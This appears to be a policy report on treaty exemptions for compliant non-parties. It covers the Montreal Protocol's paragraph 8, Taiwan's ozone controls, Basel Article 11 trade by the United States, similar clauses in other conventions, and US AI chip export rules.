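The 1994 regulation comes closest of the five to satisfying the GATT argument. Its Article 13 made Taiwan's trade depend on its conduct, whereas Taiwan kept its trade regardless of conduct under the British and American reading and could lose it regardless under the 1991 wording. But the article still gave the Commission discretion to refuse a territory that qualified, and it did not provide for a hearing or written reasons. It also left unclear whether Taiwan could send its data to Brussels instead of to the Secretariat, a United Nations body.

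### How Taiwan applied the limits

Taiwan adopted the controls in its own law. According to *Environmental Policies and Countermeasures for Phase-Out of Ozone-Depleting Substances (ODS)* (2024), a preprint on Taiwan, the government set up a group of ministries in 1989 to plan its response to the Protocol. The economics ministry began regulating the chemicals in 1993. Taiwan consumed no halons from 1994 and no CFCs, carbon tetrachloride or methyl chloroform from 1996. Those were the Protocol's deadlines for industrial countries, although no treaty body had ever classified Taiwan as one.

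For HCFCs the government copied the industrial countries' percentages:

| From | Share of baseline | Weighted tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 100% | 638.2 |
| 2004 | 65% | 414.8 |
| 2010 | 25% | 159.5 |
| 2015 | 10% | 63.8 |
| 2020 | 0.5% | 3.2 |
| 2030 | 0 | 0 |

The same percentage can produce different limits if the baselines differ. According to the preprint, Taiwan's baseline was its consumption in 1996, whereas the Protocol calculates the baseline for industrial countries from their 1989 figures. If Taiwan's consumption grew between those years, as HCFC use did in many places where industry was replacing CFCs, its ceiling may have been higher than it would have been for a party. The Implementation Committee would have examined this point in a request under paragraph 8, but no comparable body examined it for Taiwan.

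The preprint is not fully reliable on details. It says in one place that Taiwan never produced HCFCs, and in another that Taiwan's only manufacturer stopped in June 2005. The second account is probably right, as it is much more specific and includes a figure for the final year, 80 weighted tonnes of HCFC-22. The preprint also dates Taiwan's main regulation to May 1997, while the WTO's *Chinese Taipei #5967 (v.1)* (2020), a notice from Taiwan's government, gives May 2007. The later date fits better with the preprint's statement that the rules followed a 2002 change to the air pollution law.

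That notice concerns Taiwan's ban on importing ozone-depleting substances, which Taiwan justifies under the health exception in Article XX. Parties to the Protocol also rely on Article XX, but unlike Taiwan, they can add that a treaty with near-universal membership obliges them to impose their bans.

Taiwan also adopted a duty similar to the one in Article 4. Its 2004 rules on methyl bromide allow importers to buy only from countries and regions that meet the Protocol's requirements and that the environment ministry has approved.

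Parties evidently went on selling to Taiwan. It imported methyl bromide throughout the decade to 2023, and since November 2014 every state has been a party for that chemical, so parties must have been the suppliers for most of that time. This is not conclusive evidence about the ban, because Taiwan allowed methyl bromide mainly for quarantine and pre-shipment treatment, which the Protocol's limits exclude. HCFCs have no such exception, and once Taiwan had stopped producing them, it could fill its remaining quota only with imports. Any HCFCs it bought after 2014 also came from parties. The ban does not seem to have stopped these exports, whether the exporting governments had adopted the American reading or had never raised the question.

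The question will come up again with HFCs. Draft rules that Taiwan published in November 2023 would freeze HFC consumption from 2024, then cut it to 90 per cent of the baseline in 2029, 70 per cent in 2035, 50 per cent in 2040 and 20 per cent in 2045. This is the timetable the Kigali Amendment sets for most developing countries, whereas Taiwan had followed the industrial countries' timetable for every earlier group of chemicals.

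When the ban on HFC trade with non-parties begins in 2033, Taiwan's draft would allow it 90 per cent of its baseline, while industrial countries will be down to 30 per cent. If the parties hold to the literal reading of "State", the gap will make no difference to Taiwan's trade. If a government applies a conduct test like the one in Article 13 of the 1994 regulation, it will have to choose which timetable Taiwan should have met, because the Protocol assigns timetables only to parties. Taiwan would pass under the timetable for developing countries but fail under the one for industrial countries.

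## Why states used the exemption only until they ratified

Between 1992 and 2012 the parties exempted fifteen named states under paragraph 8. They expected all fifteen to ratify, and only Colombia was outside the Protocol itself. The count comes from the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Trade with non-parties in compliance with the Protocol*, which lists nine decisions. In three of these the parties set general rules, and in the other six they exempted particular states:

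- Colombia, which had joined neither the Protocol nor the London Amendment
- Jordan, Malta, Poland and Turkey, which had not ratified the London Amendment
- Belgium, Poland, Portugal and Tajikistan, which had not ratified the Beijing Amendment by 2005
- Bahrain, Bolivia, Chad, Ecuador, Haiti, Kenya and Nicaragua, which had not ratified it by 2012

Poland appears twice because it was late with both amendments.

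Other records support the count. LegaCarta's *Protocol to the 1985 Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer*, which lists when states joined, shows that Belgium became a party in 1988, Bahrain in 1990 and Bolivia in 1994, long before their exemptions. The Protocol reached universal ratification in 2009, so the seven states exempted in 2012 must already have been parties.

The wording of the decisions also links the exemption to ratification. Colombia's exemption was to end when the treaties entered into force for it, and the parties recorded that the other fourteen states planned to ratify. The parties have not renewed any exemption since 2005.

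The figure of fifteen leaves out states that got temporary relief just by filing papers. Including the 1993 filings and the 2004 declarations, at least 38 governments used one route or another. Twelve of the governments that filed in 1993 were outside the Protocol itself, so Colombia was not the only such state to benefit. But the parties let the relief for those twelve lapse in November 1993, and none of them later obtained its own finding.

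Belgium, Nicaragua and Poland each sought the exemption for the London Amendment and again for the Beijing Amendment. All three had ratified the London Amendment by the time they needed the exemption for Beijing, so the cause looks more like slow ratification at home than an objection to the treaty.

### What a complying outsider gave up

For a developing country, the main loss from staying outside the Protocol was funding, since it would have had to pay for meeting every limit itself. The Multilateral Fund, which the parties set up in 1990 and industrial countries pay for, covers the agreed extra costs that developing-country parties face in meeting the limits. The parties had provided more than $3 billion through it by November 2014, according to a speech by France's environment minister in UNEP's *Report of the tenth meeting of the Conference of the Parties* (2014). UNEP puts the amount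 approved for North Korea alone at $22.9 million.

Victor thought this money had done more than the Implementation Committee to get developing countries to report their data. He found only one threat to cut off a country's funding, made against Mauritania, and it worked almost immediately.

Non-parties also had no vote. When the parties decided in 2007 to bring forward the HCFC freeze for developing countries, a non-party that wanted an exemption would have had to meet the new date.

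A complying non-party's remaining burden was to request the exemption each year under the 2012 procedure. If the Meeting of the Parties refused the request or postponed its decision, the non-party lost its trade with parties.

In return, a complying non-party avoided the work of ratifying and remained free to stop complying. That freedom was a smaller advantage than it seems, because Article 19 of the Protocol also lets a party withdraw on a year's notice once four years have passed since it took on the CFC limits.

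A state that complies with the controls pays for them whether or not it joins the Protocol. Their cost therefore matters only when a state is deciding whether to comply, and gives it no reason to prefer joining.

These disadvantages explain Colombia's choice better than the choices of the other fourteen states, which already belonged to the Protocol. Those states could vote at its Meetings, and the developing countries among them could presumably apply to the Fund, at least for the chemicals in the treaties they had ratified. By ratifying one more amendment, they mainly gained secure trade and an end to the yearly requests.

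### An invented example

The figures in this table are made up to illustrate the choice. They describe a developing country that imports the chemicals and cannot get them from other outsiders.

| Yearly gain or loss, $ million | Join | Comply outside, with exemption | Comply outside, no exemption | Do not comply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade in the chemicals | 15 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Cost of the controls | −10 | −10 | −10 | 0 |
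| Fund money and a vote | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Yearly request | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **8** | **4** | **−10** | **0** |

Suppose that ratifying costs another $4 million, once, in officials' time and political effort. Joining is worth $4 million a year more than complying outside, so the country recovers that cost after a year:

years to recover the cost = cost of ratifying ÷ (benefits of membership + cost of the yearly request) = 4 ÷ (3 + 1) = 1

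If its parliament needs two years to approve the treaty, the country cannot get the $8 million yet. While it waits, it can gain $4 million a year by complying with the limits under an exemption, or gain nothing by ignoring them. Complying without an exemption would cost it $10 million a year. The exemption is therefore valuable until the country can ratify. After that, it has no reason to ask again unless it expects to leave the treaty within a year.

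A late ratifier, by contrast, already has the vote and the Fund money. Ratifying the amendment saves it only the $1 million cost of its yearly request, so it would take four years to recover the cost of ratifying. On these figures, we would expect a late ratifier to keep renewing its exemption for several years, but none has done so since 2005.

One possible reason is the risk that the Meeting would not renew the exemption. If the country puts that risk at one in five, it expects to lose a fifth of its $15 million in trade, or $3 million a year. Ratifying is then worth $4 million a year, and the country again recovers the cost in one year. In 1993 the parties did let the relief lapse for most applicants. A simpler reason is that these governments had already decided to ratify and were waiting for a parliament or a ministry to finish, so they had already borne most of the cost.

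The result depends heavily on who the state is:

- A rich country pays into the Fund instead of drawing on it. France had contributed about $230 million by 2014. If the country in the example paid in $2 million a year and put no value on its vote, joining would be worth $3 million and complying outside $4 million, so it would do better to stay outside for good.
- A country that makes most of the chemicals it needs gains little from trade. If trade were worth only $5 million a year, complying outside would lose it $6 million and joining would lose it $2 million. It would do neither.
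- A government may object to being bound at all, because of its constitution or its voters. If it would pay more than $4 million a year to avoid that, it would rather comply outside permanently.

Changing the cost of the controls does not affect the choice between joining and complying outside. *Who will win the ozone game?*, a game-theory paper on the Protocol, argues that the ten-year grace period for developing countries helps make the agreement unstable. If the controls cost nothing for those years, joining would be worth $18 million and complying outside $14 million. The country would have a much stronger reason to comply, but joining would still be worth only $4 million more than complying outside, the same difference as before.

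### Research on why states joined

Economists who study environmental treaties usually ask whether an agreement is stable. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026) explains that an agreement is internally stable if no member would do better by leaving, and externally stable if no outsider would do better by joining. In the standard model, members set their emissions to maximise their joint welfare, while each outsider maximises its own. Such models tend to predict small agreements because of free riding.

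In his 1997 paper *The Strategy of Trade Sanctions in International Environmental Agreements*, Scott Barrett examined whether a trade ban like the Protocol's could change that prediction. In his model, each country has one firm, and the firms sell the same product in one another's markets. Reducing pollution raises a firm's costs but benefits every country. Each government decides whether to sign an agreement to reduce pollution, and the signatories may refuse to trade with countries that don't sign.

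Barrett found that the threat of a trade ban can keep every country in the agreement, because a country that leaves loses its trade with all the others. The signatories then never have to impose the ban. But the threat works only if enough countries sign. If few do, a ban mostly hurts the signatories, and staying out remains the better choice. A treaty can deal with this by taking effect only after a minimum number of countries have ratified. The Montreal Protocol required at least eleven, together accounting for two-thirds of estimated world consumption in 1986.

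In later work, Barrett was cautious about how far such threats can go. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, concluded that linking trade to a public good at best turns the problem into a coordination game, where each country's best choice depends on what it expects the others to do. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, argued that a climate treaty has to enforce both participation and compliance, but that trade restrictions strong enough to do so may lack credibility and legitimacy.

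The HCFC ban had this kind of credibility problem. When it began, about as many parties had ratified only the Copenhagen Amendment as had also ratified the Beijing Amendment. A strict ban would have cut trade between the two groups, and exporters in one would have lost customers in the other. *Two Margins of Climate Cooperation* (2025) models a version of this effect in climate agreements between richer and poorer regions. In the model, when members bear half of the losses that their sanctions impose on outsiders, the sanctions do less to enlarge the agreement, and emissions rise. The parties therefore had their own reason to exempt states that were about to ratify.

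Barrett's model is theoretical, so it shows that a trade ban could have produced wide membership, not that this one did. *Estimating Strategic Models of International Treaty Formation* (Wagner 2016) uses the dates on which states ratified. It models a treaty as a game in which every government decides in each period whether to take part, and the net benefit of membership grows over time. Each ratification encourages the next if members benefit one another, but governments have a reason to wait if members' efforts also benefit outsiders.

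Wagner used this model to estimate how strongly, and in which direction, governments influenced one another in three cases: the Montreal Protocol, Europe's preferential trade agreements and Germany's bilateral investment treaties. He had presented work on the Protocol in 2012 under the title *Strategic Complementarity in a Dynamic Game of Timing*. Complementarity means that governments gain more from joining as others join. One would expect this if the trade ban was working, but also if substitutes for CFCs became cheaper as more countries switched to them, or if governments simply copied their neighbours. It is hard to separate these causes using ratification dates alone.

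*Strengthening International Environmental Agreements through Trade Policy* (Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman, 2022) found that countries that liberalised trade ratified the Protocol's amendments faster. Nearly all the formal exemptions arose under those amendments. This fits the idea that the prospect of trade led governments to ratify sooner, but the association could also arise because governments that are good at concluding trade agreements are good at getting environmental treaties through parliament.

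Barrett's and Wagner's models give a government two choices, to take part or not. They do not separately represent a government that follows the rules without joining, so neither directly shows how the paragraph 8 exemption affected membership. Wagner's model does suggest that if the benefit of joining grows every year, an exemption that reduces the disadvantages of waiting will mostly delay ratification rather than prevent it.

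### Whether the clause weakened the incentive to join

In the invented example, paragraph 8 raises the most that a country can gain outside the treaty from nothing to $4 million a year. What the country does with that option depends on how much it dislikes being bound. Leaving aside the one-off cost of ratifying, the choices are:

| Yearly cost to the government of being bound | Without paragraph 8 | With paragraph 8 |
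|---|---|---|
| Under $4 million | Joins | Joins |
| $4 million to $8 million | Joins | Complies outside |
| Over $8 million | Neither joins nor complies | Complies outside |

The parties should worry about governments in the middle row, which would have joined under pressure but can use the clause to avoid joining. Those in the bottom row would never have joined, so the parties gain their compliance without losing any potential members. Whether paragraph 8 does more good than harm therefore depends on how many states of each kind there are.

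All fifteen exempted states ratified, so as far as the decisions show, the clause did not keep any of them from joining. It may have delayed some ratifications. Poland ratified the London Amendment most of a year later than it had planned, and it might have moved faster if its trade had been at risk. But states without an exemption were not quicker. All seven countries exempted in 2012 had ratified the Beijing Amendment by November 2014, while Mauritania, which never asked for an exemption, was the last party to ratify. This comparison is weak, because a government organised enough to file a request is probably also better at completing a ratification.

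The parties also applied the clause in a way that preserved the incentive to ratify. After Colombia's case, they gave every exemption an end date and accepted declarations only from governments that said they intended to ratify. A state that wanted to stay outside the Protocol indefinitely could still have applied for a finding of compliance, but no such state had obtained one.

The record is therefore evidence of how states acted when exemptions were short and ratification was strongly encouraged. Some governments might have settled for permanent exemptions instead of ratifying if the parties had offered them on the same evidence of compliance.

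### The states that did not apply

Perhaps few states used paragraph 8 because there was little need for it, rather than because ratifying was the better choice, as this section has assumed so far. The OECD counted 163 ratifications of the Protocol in its 1997 study of the trade measures, and by late 2009 every state had joined. There were still late ratifiers, but most of them did not need an exemption because the parties had adopted a generous interpretation in 2003. If the parties had applied the HCFC ban strictly in 2004, they might have faced dozens of exemption requests.

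This explanation works well for the years after 2003. It works less well for 1993, when the ban on exports of CFCs and halons had just begun and many states were still outside. The first 22 countries in LegaCarta's alphabetical list run from Afghanistan to Bosnia and Herzegovina. Eleven of them had not joined the Protocol by 31 March 1993, the deadline for filing data, and none of the eleven filed:

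| Joined the Protocol | States that had not filed by March 1993 |
|---|---|
| 1993 or 1994 | Bahamas, Benin, Bolivia |
| 1996 to 2000 | Albania, Angola, Armenia, Azerbaijan, Belize |
| 2004 or later | Afghanistan, Andorra, Bhutan |

These states come from one part of an alphabetical list, so they are not a proper sample, but they clearly had the opportunity to use the exemption because any non-party could file for it. Afghanistan, Andorra and Bhutan then spent more than a decade under the trade ban, and no decision of the parties exempts them.

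These states may have had several reasons for not using the exemption. Some used very small amounts of the chemicals, and Afghanistan, Angola, Armenia and Azerbaijan were at war. A government that could not count its imports could not have filed, even if it met every limit. Others may have kept buying from parties that did not enforce the ban. These reasons have little to do with a preference for joining, since a state that could not manage the paperwork for an exemption could hardly have managed the reporting required of members.

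The same thing happened on a smaller scale in 2004. The Implementation Committee suggested paragraph 8 for nine countries that year, but only Belgium and Tajikistan ever obtained a finding.

Mauritania, the last party without the Beijing Amendment, had the clearest need for the exemption. For the parties' meeting of November 2014, UNEP lists no request under paragraph 8 in the Committee's business, and it does not list Mauritania among the countries attending. Mauritania had responded quickly two decades earlier when its Fund money was threatened, but apparently did not when it lost its right to trade HCFCs. This is weak evidence that threats to funding work better than trade bans, because it comes from one country's behaviour over two different matters.

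Low need and low capacity explain much of why other states did not apply, so we cannot infer from fifteen cases that states in general prefer joining the Protocol to complying outside it. The fifteen were self-selected, since governments applied only if they expected to pass, and most applied because they were already ratifying and needed time. Even in 2003, most of the twenty requests came from governments in that position.

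No government that could have ratified the Montreal Protocol but refused on principle, while still keeping to every limit, asked for an exemption. Governments do take this position on other treaties, as the United States has done for decades with the Basel Convention on hazardous waste. Taiwan followed the Montreal Protocol's limits without joining, but it had no choice about membership and never filed for an exemption. The parties therefore never dealt with a government in the middle or bottom row of the example's table, and they never found out whether the clause would have kept such a government out of the treaty or only brought it into line with the limits.

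## Compliant outsiders under other treaties

The parties to the Montreal Protocol gave fifteen states short exemptions, and all fifteen later ratified it. Perhaps only states planning to join want such an exemption, or perhaps the yearly expiry and the need for a vote of all the parties discouraged other states. Other treaties that restrict trade with non-parties set different time limits and let someone other than the parties as a whole confirm that a non-party complies. The Basel Convention is the best test of these explanations, because the United States has traded waste under the convention's exception for 34 years without joining.

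### The Basel Convention's exception

The Basel Convention controls international shipments of hazardous waste and some other kinds, such as household waste. Governments adopted it on 22 March 1989, and it entered into force on 5 May 1992, according to the United Nations' *Basel Convention on the Control of Transboundary Movements of Hazardous Wastes*. It has 191 parties. Under its main tool, prior informed consent, the exporting country notifies the importing country and any transit countries, and the waste may leave only after they agree in writing.

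Article 4(5) of the Basel Convention forbids parties to trade the controlled wastes with non-parties, but Article 11 allows such trade under a separate agreement. The text reproduced in InforMEA's *Basel Convention on the Control of Transboundary Movements of Hazardous Wastes* requires the agreement to contain provisions "not less environmentally sound" than the Convention's own, and the parties that make it must notify the Basel Secretariat. Agreements that a party made before the Convention took effect for it need only be "compatible with" environmentally sound management, arguably a lower standard.

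An Article 11 agreement does not need approval from a meeting of the parties. A government that wants to trade under one decides for itself whether the agreement meets the standard, and the other parties learn of it from that government's notice and annual report. The Convention sets no expiry date for these agreements.

Trade under Article 11 depends on the terms of the agreement, whereas trade under paragraph 8 of the Montreal Protocol depends on the outsider's whole record. For example, Basel parties must minimize the waste they generate, but a non-party can trade under Article 11 without doing so. The United States is therefore a compliant outsider only for the shipments its agreements cover.

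### How the United States trades without joining

The United States signed the Convention in 1990, and the Senate approved ratification in 1992. The president still cannot ratify the treaty until Congress passes a law to implement it, according to EPA's *Frequent Questions on International Agreements on Transboundary Shipments of Waste*.

Yang and Fulton (2016), in *The Case for U.S. Ratification of the Basel Convention on Hazardous Wastes*, argue that uncertainty over whether existing US law gives the government enough authority has delayed ratification more than Washington politics, the usual explanation. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Out of Sight, Out of Mind* describes two Basel requirements that Congress would have to add to US law. Shippers would need assurances that their waste will be disposed of soundly, and the government would need the power to bring back illegally shipped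 waste.

The United States began to ratify the treaty and then stalled, rather than rejecting it on principle. Poland's ratification of the London Amendment stalled in much the same way, but Poland completed it in four years.

Meanwhile, it has built up a set of agreements. The table draws on EPA's answers and EPA's *International Agreements on Transboundary Shipments of Hazardous Waste*.

| Agreement with | Date | What it covers |
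|---|---|---|
| Canada | 1986, amended 1992 | Hazardous and municipal waste in both directions, for recycling or disposal |
| Mexico | 1986, amended 2012 | Hazardous waste to the US for recycling or disposal, and to Mexico for recycling only |
| OECD members | 1992, revised 2001 | Waste for recovery, in both directions |
| Malaysia | 1995 | Hazardous waste to the US only |
| Costa Rica | 1997 | Hazardous waste to the US only |
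| Philippines | 2001 | Hazardous waste to the US only |
| Canada | 2020 | Non-hazardous scrap and waste, in both directions |

The most important agreement is a decision of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of 38 mostly rich countries, and it binds the United States. The OECD adopted it on 30 March 1992, five weeks before the Basel Convention entered into force, so it could count as an earlier agreement for every member that joined Basel. The decision sorts waste into a green list, which companies can ship like ordinary goods, and an amber list, which requires notice and consent.

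These agreements have large gaps. The OECD decision covers only recovery, which includes recycling, so Canada is the only country where the United States can send hazardous waste for disposal. No agreement lets the United States export controlled waste outside the OECD scheme, except to Canada and Mexico, which are OECD members. EPA lists 36 other countries in that scheme, which leaves about 150 Basel parties that may not accept controlled waste from the United States.

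### Plastic and electronic waste

The agreements do not expire, but Basel's parties keep adding to the list of controlled wastes. Each addition extends the ban on trade with non-parties to material that an older agreement may not cover.

In May 2019 the parties to the Basel Convention brought most plastic scrap under the treaty, effective 1 January 2021. Clean, sorted plastic bound for a recycler can still move freely. Mixed or dirty plastic needs consent, and parties can no longer trade it with the United States unless an agreement covers it. Before 2021 they could trade most plastic scrap with the United States as freely as with one another.

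OECD members could not agree to adopt most of the plastic rules, according to Recycling Today, and their requirements now differ. EPA's *New International Requirements for the Export and Import of Plastic Recyclables* explains that most OECD countries require consent and that some may not allow the trade with the United States. US consent is partly a formality, because US law does not regulate imports of non-hazardous waste. When Mexico asks whether a plastic shipment may enter the United States, EPA replies that it will "neither consent nor object", which counts as consent.

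Canada and the United States went further in October 2020, shortly before the parties' new controls on mixed and dirty plastic waste took effect. They agreed that this waste could cross their border without prior consent, the Convention's main safeguard, if it was destined for environmentally sound management in either country.

This is hard to reconcile with Article 11. In an opinion on the OECD decision, lawyers at the Center for International Environmental Law, an advocacy group, argued that an agreement between parties and non-parties must protect the environment at least as well as the Convention does. Canada could reply that the waste still has to be managed soundly and that the arrangement excludes shipments to third countries. Canada did not have to persuade the other Basel parties first, whereas under the Montreal Protocol it would have had to persuade a Meeting of the Parties.

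The same problem arose over electronic waste. In June 2022 the Basel parties extended the consent requirement from hazardous electronic waste to all electronic waste, starting on 1 January 2025. The OECD decision would have adopted the change automatically, but Japan objected on 16 August 2022 (OECD, 2023). Japan wanted some material, such as circuit boards, to stay on the green list. Talks ran until February 2024 without a consensus, and the OECD left each member to apply its own controls (OECD, 2024).

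By January 2025 most OECD members had chosen the Basel rules. *OECD nations announce individual Basel decisions* (Staub, 2025) lists five that had not fully adopted them: Canada, Israel, Japan, New Zealand and the United States. Canada, Israel and New Zealand said they supported the changes but could not accept them in time. An American company can therefore still send circuit boards to Japan without prior consent, but needs consent to send them to Germany. It cannot lawfully send them to Thailand, because Thailand belongs to Basel and has no agreement to take American waste.

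The Basel Convention's trade controls may extend to clothing next. A Basel working group was due to discuss used textiles in June 2026, and the parties are to decide in April 2027 how to proceed, according to the National Law Review's *Basel Convention Parties to Review Options for Addressing Waste Textiles at OEWG-15*.

### Whether the ban stopped the trade

American electronic waste kept reaching countries that had no agreement to take it. The Basel Action Network, which campaigns against waste exports, said ten companies had shipped more than 10,000 containers of discarded electronics between January 2023 and February 2025. Resource Recycling reports the group's totals as about 169,000 tonnes, worth more than $1 billion. Most of the waste went to Malaysia. The group estimated that electronic waste may have made up about 6 per cent of all US exports to Malaysia in 2023–2025, according to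 Fortune (2025).

These are a campaign group's estimates, and most of the shipments came in the first 24 of the 26 months, when the Basel Convention still controlled only hazardous electronic waste. Much of the trade may not have breached the Convention, whether or not it broke Malaysian law.

Plastic gives clearer evidence of weak enforcement. Basel's ban on trading mixed and dirty plastic with non-parties began in January 2021, but Malaysia did not limit its import approvals to waste from Basel parties until July 2025, according to AFP's *NGOs laud tougher Malaysia plastic trash import laws* (2025). Just before the change, a broker quoted by Resource Recycling (2025) said Malaysia's scrap plastic market was at "a virtual standstill". The new law also tightened the rules for everyone else, so it is unclear how much of the standstill came from excluding the United States.

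In April 2026 Malaysia banned all imports of electronic waste, whether from parties or non-parties. Mongabay's *Malaysia implements total e-waste import ban to curb toxic trade* (2026) describes the aim as closing illegal recycling yards that rely on falsified paperwork. Joining would therefore no longer help the United States export electronic waste to Malaysia.

### Whether the exception kept the United States out

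Article 11 probably reduced the pressure on the United States to ratify. The country could still trade with its neighbours and other rich countries, and mainly lost the right to export to poorer ones. American recyclers who wanted access to Japan or Germany had little reason to lobby Congress for a new law.

But the United States might have stayed out of Basel anyway. Yang and Fulton describe the convention as one of several environmental treaties that the country has failed to ratify. The pressure to join rose when the ban expanded to cover plastic waste in 2021 and all electronic waste in 2025, but the United States still had not ratified by June 2026. If access to the waste trade were decisive, Congress would probably have shown more interest by now.

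The United States behaved differently under the Montreal Protocol, ratifying the Beijing Amendment just before the ban on HCFC trade began. It had more at stake there because American companies made and exported HCFCs, whereas a country that cannot export its waste can usually bury it at home. The Clean Air Act also already gave EPA authority over ozone-depleting chemicals. Either difference could explain the contrast, even if the wording of the two exemptions played no part.

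### Certificates from the outsider

Four other treaties rely on the outsider's own paperwork.

The Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species (CITES, 1973) requires permits for trade in listed animals and plants. Under Article X, a party may accept "comparable documentation" from a non-party if it "substantially conforms" to the treaty's requirements. The non-party's authorities issue the documents, and each party decides whether to accept them. CITES requires a separate permit for each consignment, so each permission covers only one consignment.

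American rules specify what a non-party's CITES documents must contain. According to J. J. Keller's *What additional information is required on a non-Party CITES document?* (2022), an export document for the most protected species must certify that the non-party's scientific authority has given its advice. The non-party's management authority must also be satisfied that the specimen was legally acquired, according to FindLaw's *What additional information is required on a non–Party CITES document?*.

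The weakness is that a corrupt or careless authority can certify anything. In a resolution that is still in force, the CITES parties noted that illegal traders appeared to avoid parties and look for routes through non-parties. *Resolution Conf. 9.5 (Rev. CoP16)* refers to earlier resolutions on the subject from 1981 and 1992. Parties would probably not have kept revising these rules if non-parties had stopped trading, so countries have probably used Article X regularly, though the resolutions do not show how much.

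The Stockholm Convention of 2001 restricts long-lasting toxic chemicals such as DDT. Under its Article 3, a party may export a listed chemical that still has a permitted use to a non-party that certifies how it will use the chemical and commits to limiting releases and managing the waste. The non-party must renew the certificate every year, as under Montreal's 2012 procedure, but it sends the certificate to the exporting party, which forwards it to the Secretariat within sixty days, and no meeting votes on it.

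The Minamata Convention of 2013 applies a similar rule to mercury. A non-party that wants to import mercury must give written consent and certify that it has protective measures in place and will use the mercury only in ways the treaty allows parties to use it. It can instead file a general notification with the Secretariat, which stays valid until the non-party withdraws it. A non-party that sells mercury to a party normally has to certify that the mercury does not come from a source the treaty rules out, such as a new mercury mine.

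The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since April 1997, has separate trade rules for three lists of chemicals. Parties may never send the most dangerous ones, on Schedule 1, to non-parties. For the first three years, they could send non-parties Schedule 2 chemicals, such as the mustard-gas ingredient thiodiglycol, if the recipient's government provided an end-use certificate. After that, they had to stop the trade. They may still send non-parties Schedule 3 chemicals, such as phosgene, which have large civilian markets, if the recipient's government provides a certificate. The certificate must state that the buyer will use the chemical only for permitted purposes and will not pass it on, and it must name the end users.

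The Schedule 2 rule resembles Montreal's temporary exemptions, except that its deadline was in the treaty from the start and applied to every outsider on the same day. Governments could plan for it but could not hope for an extension. By 2024 only Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan were outside the treaty. Most members probably had reasons other than the chemical trade for joining a ban on chemical weapons, so the high membership is little evidence of the deadline's effect.

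### What the comparison can support

| Treaty and provision | Who vouches for the outsider | How long permission lasts | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol, Article 4(8) | The Meeting of the Parties | Usually until the next yearly Meeting | Fifteen states, all of which ratified |
| Basel Convention, Article 11 | The governments that make the separate agreement | No expiry | The United States since 1992 |
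| CITES, Article X | The outsider's own authorities | One consignment | Probably regular; amount not established |
| Stockholm Convention, Article 3 | The outsider's government | One year | Not established |
| Minamata Convention, Article 3 | The outsider's government | Until withdrawn, for a general notification | Not established |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, Schedules 2 and 3 | The outsider's government | Schedule 2 until April 2000; Schedule 3 open-ended, with certificates | Not established |

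These exemptions can last for decades. The United States has used one for 34 years, and its trading partners have helped to keep it going. The Montreal Protocol is the only treaty in the table that requires an outsider to wait for a decision by all the parties.

One long exemption under Basel cannot show that Montreal's design kept its own exemptions short. Basel differs from Montreal in who decides, what they test, how long permission lasts and how much the trade is worth, and its main user is a country that often leaves environmental treaties unratified. Any of these could explain why the exemption lasted longer. The other four treaties do not help separate these explanations, because their texts show how the permission works but not how many outsiders rely on it or later join.

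The treaties in the table are also a small and uneven selection. The WTO's *Matrix on Trade Measures Pursuant to Selected Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (2007) reviews non-party provisions in fourteen agreements, only four of which are in the table. Its glossary includes a category from fisheries agreements, "Cooperating non-Contracting Parties, Entities or Fishing Entities", which is broad enough to include a government like Taiwan's. Checking how long outsiders have held that status and how many later joined would be a better test than adding more treaty texts to the table.

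## How chip export rules and proposed AI agreements treat outside states

No agreement among states yet limits AI chips or large training runs. Each government whose companies design or make the chips decides which foreign buyers may have them. The US government's decisions matter most, because Nvidia and most of its rivals are American and US rules also cover many chips made abroad with American technology. Every other country is an outsider with no treaty to ratify, so it can secure its supply only by satisfying the US government.

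### The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025

A week before it left office, the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule came from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs US export controls. It would have let eighteen close allies buy chips without limit, while China and other countries of concern would have remained largely shut out. Buyers in each country in between would have shared a national quota. Crouse (2025), in *Trump Rescinds Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, Huawei Chip Exports Crackdown Remains*, names India, Switzerland and Mexico among these countries.

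The table lists the main limits from the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), measured in advanced graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing.

| Buyer | Limit |
|---|---|
| Anyone in the eighteen allied countries | None |
| Anyone placing a small order in a middle country | About 1,700 GPUs, with no licence and no effect on the quota |
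| All other buyers in a middle country, together | 50,000 GPUs |
| The same buyers, if their government signed an arrangement with the United States | 100,000 GPUs |
| A company from a middle country that met American security standards | 320,000 GPUs over two years |
| A company from a close ally that met the same standards | Up to 7% of the company's worldwide AI capacity |

The doubled quota came closest to Article 4, paragraph 8 of the Montreal Protocol, because it gave a country more chips for adopting controls. To qualify, a government had to align its export controls, technology security and clean energy efforts with those of the United States, and American officials had to agree to sign an agreement with it. A government that adopted the same controls without a signed agreement would have stayed at 50,000 chips, however strictly it enforced them.

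The reward for signing was also relatively small, since one approved company could buy more than three times the whole quota of a country that had signed. A government short of chips therefore had more to gain from getting one local company through the security checks than from signing an arrangement.

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced the rule's withdrawal in BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's alert, mentions protests from industry and from US partners and allies. The rule was withdrawn too early to show whether governments would have tightened their controls to get the larger quota.

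### Eighteen months between rules

The withdrawal lifted the quotas on Switzerland and Mexico and required nothing from either government in return. BIS promised a replacement rule but had not published one by June 2026, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026).

The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, issued a decision on 12 May 2026 about the policy of not enforcing the Diffusion Rule. The law firm Pillsbury thought the decision clarified the difference between using discretion in enforcing a regulation and suspending it altogether. The firm noted that the rule was still legally in effect, so companies had to judge for themselves how much risk they ran by ignoring it.

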